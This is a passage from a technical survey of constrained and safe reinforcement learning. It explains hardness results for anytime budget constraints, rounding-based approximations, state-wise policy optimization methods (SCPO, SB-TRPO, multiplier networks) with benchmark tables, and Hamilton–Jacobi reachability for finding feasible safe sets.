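This changes with two budgets, for instance one for fuel and one for wear. McMahan and Zhu use another classic hard problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The agent goes through the list, and at each step one action charges the number to the first budget while the other charges it to the second. Each budget is half the sum of the list. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 the budgets are 5 and 5, and the agent can succeed by charging 3 and 2 to one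 and the rest to the other. In general, a policy stays within both budgets exactly when it splits the list evenly, so finding any safe policy is NP-hard. (Under expected-cost constraints the same task is trivial, because tossing a fair coin at every step meets both limits on average.)

This also rules out approximation in the usual sense. An algorithm that guaranteed a safe policy with even 1% of the best reward would still have to find a safe policy, and that alone is hard. A fast algorithm for two or more budgets must therefore allow some overspending or handle only a restricted version of the problem.

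### The best reward can jump

In the three-item problem, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.99 reduces the best reward from 14 to 9, because items B and C no longer fit together and the best policy takes A alone. Under an expected-cost constraint, the same change reduces the best reward only from 14.6 to 14.586.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the optimal value changes continuously with the rewards but can jump by any amount when a cost or the budget changes slightly. For example, if the only rewarding action costs exactly the whole budget, reducing the budget slightly rules out that action and all its reward.

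The usual linear program cannot handle an anytime constraint, which limits the running total of cost at every step. Its unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the budget is an upper limit on the average cost. The program's optimal value is a concave function of the budget, so it cannot jump at any budget above the smallest one that some policy can meet. The optimal value under an anytime constraint can jump at such budgets, so no program of this form can compute it. A linear program over every pair of state and running total would work, but the number of pairs is what makes the problem hard in the first place.

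### When few totals are possible

These results describe the worst case, and many problems are much easier. McMahan and Zhu measure difficulty by the cost diversity $D$, the largest number of different totals the agent could face at any one step. In the three-item problem, the total is 0 or 6 after the first item, 0, 5 or 6 after the second, and 0, 5, 6 or 10 after the third, so $D$ is 4. With $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and at most $n$ possible costs for each action, the exact method takes time proportional to $HS^2AnD$. If the agent must learn the environment by trial and error, the experience it needs also grows in proportion to $D$.

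Low-precision costs keep $D$ small. If $k$ bits are enough to write every cost as a whole number of some common unit, then with $d$ budgets

$$D \le \left(H \cdot 2^{k+1}\right)^d.$$

For 100 steps, 8-bit costs and one budget, the bound is 51,200 totals, which is easy to handle. With two budgets it is about 2.6 billion. The exact method's running time is exponential only in the precision $k$ and the number of budgets. It is polynomial if the number of budgets is fixed and $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. This is consistent with the hardness result, because knapsack problems are hard only when the weights have many digits.

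McMahan and Zhu point out that computers store numbers with fixed precision, so the method takes polynomial time in any real system. Even so, the bound is close to a trillion totals for 32-bit costs and 100 steps. They acknowledge that the method can require too much computation to be practical when the precision is high.

### Rounding costs down

If precise costs make the problem hard, one remedy is to round them. McMahan and Zhu choose a unit $\ell$ and round each cost down to a multiple of it before adding it to the total. The rounded total never exceeds the true one, so every policy that stays within the budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore achieves at least the optimal value of the original problem. Rounding removes less than $\ell$ of cost per step, so after $H$ steps the true total can exceed the budget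 by at most $H\ell$. Setting $\ell = \varepsilon/H$ limits the excess to $\varepsilon$, with certainty and at every step.

With a unit of 2, the weights 6, 5 and 5 round down to 6, 4 and 4. Items A and B have a total rounded weight of 10, so the agent takes both and earns 16, which is more than the true optimum of 14. Their actual weight is 11, which exceeds the budget by 1, below the guaranteed maximum excess of $3 \times 2 = 6$.

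Rounding avoids both hardness results because it lets the policy slightly exceed its budgets. It takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the largest cost is not enormous compared with the budget. Some condition of this kind is necessary, since McMahan and Zhu prove that if large costs and large refunds can nearly cancel, finding an optimal-value policy that overspends by at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard.

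An engineer who cannot accept any overspending can run the same method with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$. The real total then never exceeds $B$, but the reward is only guaranteed to be at least the optimum for the smaller budget. That can be far below the optimum for $B$, because a small change in the budget can make the optimum jump. In the three-item problem, the method earns 9 instead of 14 for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 4, so making $\varepsilon$ smaller does not help. With two budgets, the method may find no policy at all. In the number-splitting problem, each half must use its whole budget, so any cut to the budgets leaves no solution.

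### How fast the methods run

McMahan and Zhu timed their methods on random knapsack problems, drawing every value and weight uniformly between 0 and 1. At 15 steps with a budget of 15, the exact method took about a minute. At 100 steps with a budget of 100, the rounding method took about 2 seconds when it could overspend by up to 10%, and at most 0.0008 seconds when it could spend up to twice the budget.

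The large budgets were meant to produce as many different totals as possible, so these runs are a reasonable test of how much bookkeeping each method needs. But they don't test the constraint, because every policy is safe. No item weighs more than 1, so 100 items weigh at most 100.

Other runs used budgets of 0.1 and 10 with 10 to 50 steps, and in these runs the constraint often mattered. McMahan and Zhu compared the rounding method, which earns at least the optimum, with the smaller-budget method, which earns at most the optimum. The two were close even in the worst of ten trials, so both must have been near the optimum. On problems small enough for the exact method, the smaller-budget method earned the best reward in nearly every trial. This is probably because a problem with many small random items usually has several almost equally good selections, so a drop like the one from 14 to 9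 should be uncommon.

### Rounding rewards instead

The optimal value can jump when the costs change slightly, but not when the rewards do, which suggests rounding the rewards and leaving the costs exact. McMahan's algorithm does this, finds the lowest cost at which the agent can reach each level of reward, and then picks the highest level that the budget allows. In the three-item problem, a reward of 9 needs a cost of 6, 14 needs 10 and 16 needs 11, so the highest reachable reward with a budget of 10 is 14.

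Rounding the rewards down reduces the number of levels. With a unit of 8, the values 9, 7 and 7 become 8, 0 and 0, so the algorithm chooses only A. This loses 5 of the 14 available, but the cost of 6 is within the budget. A smaller unit can make the loss as small as desired.

When the next state is random, a target for the total reward has to be divided among the possible next states. At each step the agent chooses an action and a reward target $v_{s'}$ for every next state $s'$, such that

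$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v,$$

where $v$ is its current target. Choosing these targets is itself a kind of knapsack problem, so the algorithm handles the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums as it goes.

The algorithm returns a deterministic policy that never breaks the limit and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic policy. It handles one constraint, which can be an anytime, almost-sure total-cost, or expected-cost constraint. Whether a fast approximation existed for deterministic policies under an expected-cost constraint had been open for nearly 25 years. The method needs rewards that are not too large, or non-negative rewards if the error is a percentage of the optimum. It avoids the hardness result for one budget, but it cannot handle two budgets or a chance constraint, because even finding a policy that satisfies the constraints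 is NP-hard in those cases.

### Several constraints of different kinds

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, covers these remaining cases by allowing a little overspending again. The running total is not enough for an expected-cost constraint, because whether the average stays within the limit depends on what happens in every possible branch of the episode. The agent therefore carries an allowance $b$ for its future cost and divides it among the possible next states:

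$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

Suppose the allowance is 10, the action costs 4, and two next states are equally likely. Under a constraint on expected cost, the agent may allow 2 in one state and 10 in the other, since these average to the remaining 6. An almost-sure constraint limits the largest allowance instead of the average, so neither may exceed 6. For a chance constraint, the agent also tracks its running total and counts a cost of 1 if the total exceeds the budget. The expected value of this cost is the probability of exceeding the budget. Because all three kinds of constraint now have the same form, one algorithm can handle a mixture of them. It rounds the allowances to a grid, much as the earlier method rounded the totals.

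The policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint with permitted failure probability $\delta$, the total cost exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. McMahan describes this as the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints, for deterministic policies under several expected-cost constraints, and for mixtures of constraint types. A version for continuous states may also lose up to $\varepsilon$ in reward, and assumes that rewards, costs and transitions change smoothly with the state.

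The polynomial running time holds only for a fixed number of constraints. If that number grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that overspends by at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard. The running time also rises steeply with each constraint. For ten states and ten steps, the factors for states and steps in the worst-case bound multiply to $10^{13}$ with one constraint and $10^{23}$ with two, so a polynomial bound does not guarantee that the algorithm is practical.

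The methods for one agent therefore relax different things:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Hardness it gets round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tracking | Optimal | Within the budget | None; fast only when few totals are possible |
| Costs rounded down | At least optimal | Over by at most $\varepsilon$ | One budget and several budgets |
| Costs rounded down, budget cut by $\varepsilon$ | At least the optimum for the smaller budget | Within the budget | One budget |
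| Rewards rounded down | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal | Within the budget | One budget |
| Allowances | At least optimal | Over by at most $\varepsilon$ | One budget, several budgets, and chance constraints |

### Several agents

*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends anytime constraints to games in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward and budget. The goal is an equilibrium, a joint policy that keeps every agent within budget and in which no agent can do better for itself by a change that also keeps everyone within budget.

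Deciding whether any safe joint policy exists is NP-hard even when there are only two agents, each has a budget, and the game has one state, two joint actions and directly opposed rewards.

The exact method for games first removes dead ends, such as the village without a fuel station. It builds a tree of all the states and totals that can occur. A joint action is acceptable if everything it could lead to is acceptable, and a state with its totals is acceptable if at least one joint action from it is acceptable. Any path that remains through the last step is safe.

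The agents' choices still depend on each other after this step. For example, if two vans each use more fuel when they share a road, one van may have enough fuel for the road only if the other doesn't take it. Standard algorithms for games assume that the actions available to each agent don't depend on what the others choose, so McMahan solves a series of linear programs, working back from the last step. These find correlated equilibria, in which the agents coordinate their random choices through a shared signal. The efficiency result does not cover Nash equilibria, in which each agent randomises independently.

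As with one agent, the exact method is fast when costs have low precision. Rounding costs down makes it fast more generally, if the number of agents is fixed and no agent's costs are too large. Each agent can then exceed its budget by up to $\varepsilon$, and allowing this excess avoids the hardness of finding a safe joint policy.

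## How can policy optimization limit the worst step of an episode?

The planning methods above work on a finite list of states, or on a grid laid over continuous ones, and they slow down steeply as the problem grows. A walking robot with dozens of sensor readings and ten motors is far too large a problem for them, so researchers use policy optimization for such tasks. A neural network chooses the actions, and the algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, collects data and changes the network slightly.

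Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the expected total cost of an episode, whereas a state-wise constraint limits the cost of every step. An episode of 1,000 steps therefore has 1,000 limits, and the computation needed to handle them one by one grows nearly as the cube of the episode's length. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO; Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead puts a single limit on the largest cost in the episode. If that cost is at most $w$, so is every other cost.

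### Turning a maximum into a sum

Reinforcement learning algorithms and their theory deal with sums of costs, and a maximum is not a sum. SCPO gets around this by keeping a record $M$ of the worst cost so far. At each step it compares the new cost $C$ with the record and counts only the excess:

$$D = \max(C - M,\ 0).$$

At the first step there is no record yet, so the increment $D$ is the cost itself. Four steps with costs 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 go as follows:

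| Step | Cost $C$ | Worst cost so far $M$ | Increment $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The increments add up to 0.9, the largest cost. This works for any sequence because each increment is the amount by which the highest cost so far rises.

The state must include the record $M$ for the same reason that it includes the remaining budget in Sauté RL. The increment depends on the past through $M$, so a cost of 0.3 adds nothing at step 3 but would have added 0.3 at step 1. Zhao and colleagues call the process with the extended state $\hat s = (s, M)$ a maximum Markov decision process.

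The increments must not be discounted, because with a discount factor of 0.9, the four increments above would add up to only 0.76. CPO's theory assumes discounted costs in an endless task, so SCPO needed new proofs for undiscounted sums in episodes of limited length.

### The update

SCPO changes the policy inside a trust region, meaning that the new policy may differ only slightly from the old one, $\pi_k$. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they move apart. The algorithm also uses the advantage $A(\hat s, a)$, which is how much more reward action $a$ brings than the old policy's average choice in the same state. $A_D$ is the same quantity for the cost increments. Each update solves

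$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[A(\hat s,a)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

$$J_D(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_D(\hat s,a)\bigr] + 2(H+1)\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta/2}\ \le\ w,$$

where an episode has $H+1$ steps, $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence and $J_D(\pi_k)$ is the old policy's expected sum of increments, in other words its expected worst cost.

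The left side of the cost condition is meant as an upper bound on the new policy's expected worst cost. It adds the change that the advantages predict to the old policy's value. That prediction is slightly off because the data come from states that the old policy visits, and the new one will visit others. The last term accounts for this error. In it, $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy at any state, and the factor $H+1$ appears because small differences in behaviour accumulate over an episode and carry the robot further from the old path. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a limit on the KL divergence into a limit on how much the action probabilities can shift.

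The experiments used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.02$, which makes the last term $200\,\varepsilon$. In a task with a simple robot and eight hazards, Zhao and colleagues still found the bound only about 0.001 above true values of 0.01 to 0.05, apart from some overlap early in training. For full-length episodes, $\varepsilon$ must therefore have been a few millionths.

A second proof shows that one update can lower the expected return by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon$ for reward.

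The update cannot be solved exactly for a large network, so SCPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL limit. Because of approximation errors, there may be no update that meets both the cost and KL limits. SCPO then takes a recovery step that, as in CPO, only lowers the cost. After either kind of step, it shrinks the change until new estimates satisfy both limits. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit, SCPO instead accepts a change that does not raise the estimated cost.

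A limit of zero makes recovery steps likely, because the old policy's worst cost and the error term are both non-negative and the condition can hold only if the predicted improvement cancels both. Wagner and colleagues' small example, in which CPO loses at least half the reward, therefore also applies in principle to SCPO.

To estimate advantages, SCPO trains a network to predict how much further the highest cost so far in an episode will rise. After the worst step, the correct prediction is always zero, so most of the training data are zeros and the network learns the other values poorly. Zhao and colleagues discard zeros at random until they are as numerous as the other values. In a test with a drone and eight spherical hazards, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Duplicating the non-zero values instead did not give promising results. Discarding zeros distorts the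 predictions, however. If nine targets in ten are 0 and the tenth is 1, the correct average is 0.1, but the balanced data average 0.5.

### What the guarantee covers

The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues defines a state-wise constraint as a limit on every transition that can occur. The SCPO paper, from the same group, loosens this to a limit on each step's expected cost, then proves a bound on the expected maximum step cost, $\mathbb{E}[\max_t C_t] \le w$.

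SCPO's bound on the expected maximum cost is stricter than a limit on each step's expected cost. If an unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, the earlier policy that is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.01 per step but an expected maximum of about 0.63. The bound is still weaker than a state-wise constraint. With a limit of 0.1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in one episode out of 20 has an expected maximum of 0.05, so it satisfies SCPO's bound even though its cost in those episodes reaches ten times the limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible after training.

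When every cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum cost in an episode equals the probability that the episode contains a violation, so SCPO enforces a chance constraint. An ordinary limit on expected total cost controls this probability much less tightly. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in 5% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps has an expected total cost of 1 and an expected maximum cost of 0.05.

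In the same example, the record is already 1 after the first step in the hazard, and the other 19 steps add nothing to it. This is a weakness, because once the agent has had one accident, the constraint does not limit how many more of the same size it has.

The proof also assumes that the update has a solution and that the algorithm finds it. It does not cover recovery steps or errors from estimating the terms from a limited number of episodes.

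### Limiting the spread as well as the mean

A limit on an average ignores how widely the worst cost varies between episodes. Absolute SCPO, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds the variance. If $E$ is the mean of an episode's worst cost and $V$ its variance, the new constraint is

$$E + kV \le w,$$

with a factor $k$ that the designer chooses. The link to probability is a standard inequality, due to Cantelli, which limits how often a random quantity can land far above its mean. It implies that the worst cost stays at or below $E + kV$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(k^2V+1)$.

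The policy with one bad episode in 20 has a mean cost of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475, so it violates the constraint with limit $w = 0.1$ when $k$ is above about 1.05. If each episode's cost is 0 or 1, the constraint allows a fraction of roughly $w/(1+k)$ of episodes to be bad, which is about one in 210 for $k = 20$.

The worst cost varies both between starting positions and between runs from the same position, and the algorithm bounds these two parts of the variance separately. Zhao and colleagues report that it handled state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods on simulated robots. They describe it as the first policy optimization method to satisfy such constraints with high probability without knowing the dynamics.

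To get one confidence level for all policies, the paper replaces $V$ in the formula with $\psi$, the smallest variance any policy has, and assumes $\psi$ is positive. If a robot can stand still on safe ground, its worst cost under that policy never varies, so $\psi$ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. A positive $\psi$ may still be tiny, and with $\psi = 0.001$, a confidence of 95% requires $k$ to be about 138. No finite $k$ gives a confidence of one, so the constraint holds with high probability but not almost surely.

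### SCPO against other methods at a limit of zero

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on an extended version of Safety Gym. The main comparison used 14 test suites with five robots: a simple point robot, a three-link swimmer, a drone, a four-legged ant and a two-legged walker. The obstacles were circles on the ground, spheres in the air or solid pillars, and the cost limit was always zero. The eight other algorithms included TRPO (which ignores cost), CPO, Lagrangian TRPO, and TRPO with a safety layer that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

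The table gives the cost rate, which is the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training, in the six suites with eight obstacles. FAC is an algorithm with a separate multiplier for each state.

| Robot and obstacles | TRPO (no constraint) | Lagrangian TRPO | CPO | FAC | Safety layer | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circles | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Point, pillars | 21.2 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
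| Swimmer, circles | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 31.6 | 3.0 |
| Drone, spheres | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ant, circles | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 51.0 | 2.1 |
| Walker, circles | 9.6 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 20.4 | 2.9 |

SCPO had the lowest cost rate in all 14 suites. Its reward was within 3% of unconstrained TRPO's in 13 of them and about 7% lower in the suite with the point robot and eight pillars. Its average cost per episode at the end of training was still above zero in every suite, ranging from 0.004 to 0.26. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, so small gaps between methods mean little.

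The safety layer did worse than no constraint at all with the swimmer, ant and walker. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's assumption that the cost changes linearly with the action, which fails when a robot's motion is strongly nonlinear. The layer's rate also includes violations from the first third of training, which ran without any constraint to collect data. This does not explain the whole result, because at the end of training the ant with a safety layer still had an average cost of 4.1 per episode, against 0.19 for plain TRPO. The layer worked well with the drone, and in two of the three drone suites its final cost was lower than SCPO's.

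It is less clear why SCPO did better than CPO. Zhao and colleagues say that the other end-to-end methods failed because they minimise a discounted total instead of the maximum. But when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero, constraining the total is equivalent to constraining the maximum, so the advantage must come from how the algorithms learn. One possible reason is that a few long stays in a hazard dominate an estimate of the total, whereas a long stay raises the maximum no more than a single step at the same cost.

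In extra tests with a humanoid robot, SCPO again had the lowest cost rate but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. The humanoid took longer detours around the hazards, so its episodes had more steps.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues scaled up the penalty in the Lagrangian method. This cut its cost considerably but made it learn the task much more slowly.

### Cutting cost without giving up on reward

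In the SCPO tests, every algorithm learned to reach the goal, and the rewards were almost identical. On harder tasks, strict limits often produce a policy that is safe only because it does nothing useful, and these tests can't reveal that problem. SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues published in December 2025, addresses it. The method has no recovery step, and each update must achieve a set fraction, $\beta$, of the largest possible cost reduction. With $\beta = 1$ it behaves like CPO. Wagner and colleagues used $\beta = 0.75$ for every task.

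In practice the algorithm computes the step that raises reward most and the step that cuts cost most, then mixes them, giving the cost step just enough weight to reach the required cut. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the update must lower the cost by $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. A mixture of five sixths of the cost step and one sixth of the reward step does this, because $\tfrac56 \times 2 - \tfrac16 \times 1 = 1.5$. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the cost falls, and the reward does not fall as long as the cost step does not itself work against it.

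SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five training runs each. The comparison measured the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: safe reward | SB-TRPO: safe episodes | CPO: safe reward | CPO: safe episodes | Lagrangian TRPO: safe reward | Lagrangian TRPO: safe episodes |
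|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 11 | 81% |
| Point, push | 0.33 | 79% | −1.2 | 77% | −0.49 | 78% |
| Car, push | 0.38 | 71% | −1.3 | 93% | −0.19 | 89% |
| Point, goal | 1.6 | 68% | −1.3 | 86% | 0.09 | 79% |
| Car, goal | 1.4 | 66% | −0.73 | 82% | 0.23 | 75% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 | 100% | 880 | 100% | 72 | 60% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 48 | 98% | −3.8 | 99% | 1.3 | 33% |

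SB-TRPO earned a positive safe reward on every task, while CPO's was negative on five of the seven. On the push and goal tasks, SB-TRPO did better than CPO on reward but not on safety. About a third of its episodes on the goal tasks contained a violation, more than for CPO. On the easier tasks it was safe in almost every episode. None of the eleven algorithms achieved near-perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect causes common to all of them, such as rare cost signals and noise from limited samples.

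The angle between each policy update and the direction that improves reward fastest helps explain why CPO earned so little reward. In the circle task, this angle was mostly about 90 degrees or more for CPO, so its updates either didn't improve the reward or reduced it. For SB-TRPO, the angle was mostly 60 to 70 degrees. Changing $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly.

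Raising the other algorithms' cost limit from 0 to 15 did not close the gap. On the easier tasks they became much less safe for little extra reward, and on the harder ones they gained some reward but became clearly less safe. Wagner and colleagues did not include SCPO in the comparison, and the two papers use different tasks, so their results do not show which method is better. Both papers recommend adding a separate safeguard when the policy is deployed.

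### A separate multiplier for every state

SCPO and SB-TRPO set one limit for the whole policy. The main alternative sets a limit for every state and gives each its own Lagrange multiplier. A single multiplier penalizes risk equally on open ground and next to a hazard, so the agent tends to be too cautious on open ground and not cautious enough near the hazard. Since there are infinitely many states, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier $\lambda(s)$. Feasible actor-critic (FAC) introduced this approach in 2021. It had the second-lowest cost rate, behind SCPO, in four of the six suites above, tying with the safety layer in one of those four.

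Each state $s$ has a constraint $F(s) \le 0$, which holds exactly when the current policy stays safe forever from $s$. A common choice of $F$ is the discounted number of future unsafe steps. Training maximises the policy's return minus the penalties $\lambda(s)F(s)$, and raises the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ wherever $F(s)$ is positive.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why FAC's training oscillates. Any multiplier lags behind the policy, so the penalty is too weak while the policy becomes dangerous and too strong after it has become safe. Representing the multiplier with a network adds two problems. A high penalty at a hazard spreads to nearby safe states, and training on other states can erase the penalty in a dangerous region once the policy stops visiting it.

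The usual update also moves the multipliers by the wrong amounts, because it adjusts the network's weights instead of the multipliers. Suppose the network has one weight, $\lambda(x) = \theta x$, and the learning rate is 0.01. A violation of 1 at $x = 1$ raises $\lambda(1)$ by 0.01, but the same violation at $x = 10$ raises $\lambda(10)$ by 1. It also raises $\lambda(1)$ by 0.1, although no violation occurred at $x = 1$.

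Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, makes two main changes. It adds a quadratic penalty on violations with a strength $\rho$, so that the effective price of a violation is $\lambda + \rho F$ instead of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, $\rho = 5$ and $F = 0.4$, the policy faces a price of 4 at once and does not have to wait for the multiplier to catch up. ALaM then computes where each multiplier ought to be,

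$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\},$$

and trains the network to match these targets, as in ordinary prediction. It updates the multipliers less often than the policy, and raises $\rho$, up to a cap, while violations remain large. Zhang and colleagues report more stable training than earlier multiplier networks, and better safety and return than leading alternatives.

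They also prove that the multipliers converge to their optimal values and that, if training converges, the resulting policy is optimal. The proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that $F$ is convex in the policy, and that the networks represent every function exactly. Neural-network policies do not generally meet these conditions.

The proof also assumes that a best multiplier exists at every state. None exists at a state from which no policy can stay safe. There, $F$ is positive under every policy, so every update raises the target. If $F$ is never below 0.5 and $\rho$ is 2, each update adds at least 1, so the target grows without bound. When $F$ counts unsafe steps, it cannot be negative, so the target never falls at any state. At a state the policy can make safe, however, $F$ reaches zero and the target stops growing.

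A growing multiplier is a useful sign that the agent may be unable to stay safe from a given state, but it is harmful as a training signal. The network spreads the penalty to neighbouring states where the agent still has a choice, and the policy gives up reward there to reduce a cost it cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues' formulation avoids this problem by requiring a policy that is safe from every possible starting state. A designer who cannot guarantee such a policy must first work out which states to exclude.

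## How can a state be safe now and already doomed?

A car is 10 metres from a wall and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed of $v$ m/s takes $v^2/10$ metres, so at 10 m/s the car can stop just in time. At 12 m/s it needs 14.4 metres, so even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at 6.6 m/s. Until then it meets the constraint of not hitting the wall at every step, but no policy can prevent the crash.

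### Three sets

Let the safety margin $g(s)$ be the distance to the wall, $d$. The currently safe set contains every state with $g(s) \ge 0$, so it includes a car in front of the wall at any speed. The feasible set contains every state from which some policy can keep the margin at zero or above forever. For the car, this means $d \ge v^2/10$. A state that is currently safe but outside the feasible set is doomed.

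The safe action set links the two. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it as the actions for which every possible next state lies in the feasible set. Suppose the car can coast or brake at up to 5 m/s², and chooses again every 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres from the wall, its options are:

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Safe actions |
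|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | Coast, or brake at any strength |
| 9.6 | 9.2 | Brake at 0.9 m/s² or harder |
| 10 | 10 | Brake at 5 m/s² |
| 12 | 14.4 | None |

A filter that checks only whether the next state is currently safe would let the car at 12 m/s coast, because 0.1 seconds later it would still be 8.8 metres from the wall. The filter would approve eight such steps in a row, leaving the car 0.4 metres from the wall, where every action fails the check, including full braking.

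Checking against the feasible set avoids this. Every state in the feasible set has at least one safe action, and every safe action leads to another state in the set, so the agent never runs out of safe actions. This property is called persistent feasibility. Oh and colleagues prove that, for an agent starting in the feasible set, the policies that choose only safe actions are exactly the ones that satisfy the constraint forever with probability one. The car that drove to a village without a fuel station lost persistent feasibility when it took the road there, although its fuel budget was still positive.

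### The safety value

To find the feasible set, it helps to give each state a number that describes its whole future. In a deterministic environment, where an action always leads to the same next state, the safety value of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest margin it will ever reach:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A policy's value is zero or more exactly when the policy stays safe forever. The safety value of the state, $V(s)$, is the highest value any policy can achieve, and the feasible set consists of the states with $V(s) \ge 0$. For the car, $V = d - v^2/10$, which is the distance from the wall at which it would come to rest under full braking if the model let it drive through the wall. At 10 metres from the wall and 12 m/s, the value is $-4.4$.

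The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The best policy picks the action with the better of the possible futures, so

$$V(s) = \max_a \min\bigl(g(s),\, V(s')\bigr),$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. (Many papers flip the sign, so that positive values are unsafe, and swap max and min.)

Value iteration solves this equation by starting from a guess, here the margin itself, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. As an example, five states form a chain on a slope that gets slippery. The agent has a choice in states 1 and 2, slides forward whatever it does in states 3 and 4, and crashes in state 5.

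| State | Can move to | Margin $g$ | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A third sweep changes nothing. States 1 and 2 form the feasible set, and states 3 and 4 are doomed. In state 2 the only safe action is to go back, although a one-step check would also allow moving to state 3, whose margin is 2. Each sweep carries information about a future crash back one state, so the number of sweeps depends on how long a doomed state can delay the crash.

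Engineers call this kind of computation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that replaces the recursion in continuous time. The usual solvers put a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for the car but $10^{18}$ for a quadrotor with nine state variables, which is why researchers turned to learning.

### Why learning needs a discount

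Starting from the margins, as above, gives the right answer, but the equation also has wrong solutions. If every state in the chain has the value −10, the update returns −10 everywhere, because $\min(g, -10) = -10$. A neural network starts from arbitrary values and can settle on one of these wrong solutions.

Learning algorithms for ordinary rewards don't have this problem because their update is a contraction. It brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor, so there is only one solution and every guess converges to it. The safety update has no such factor. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version that does:

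$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \max_a \min\bigl(g(s),\, V(s')\bigr).$$

After this update, the difference between two guesses is at most $\gamma$ times what it was. The false solution also disappears, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ the first update raises the value of state 1 from −10 to −8.6. An agent can now learn the values from observed transitions, without knowing the dynamics, by moving its estimate for a state a little towards the right-hand side each time. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

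Discounting can shift the boundary of the computed safe set outward. The new right-hand side mixes the old one with $g(s)$, which is never smaller than the old one, so the discounted value is never below the true value. The set of states with a discounted value of zero or more therefore contains the whole feasible set and may also contain doomed states. In the chain, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives states 3 and 4 the values −0.52 and −0.8, which are correctly negative because both states are doomed. But if the slide began two states earlier, with margins of 4 and 3, the first of those states would get +0.25 and be wrongly classified as safe.

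For the car at 10 metres, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the exact solution of the discounted equation puts the boundary at these speeds:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest speed labelled safe (m/s) | Sweeps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.7 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 10.4 | 229 |
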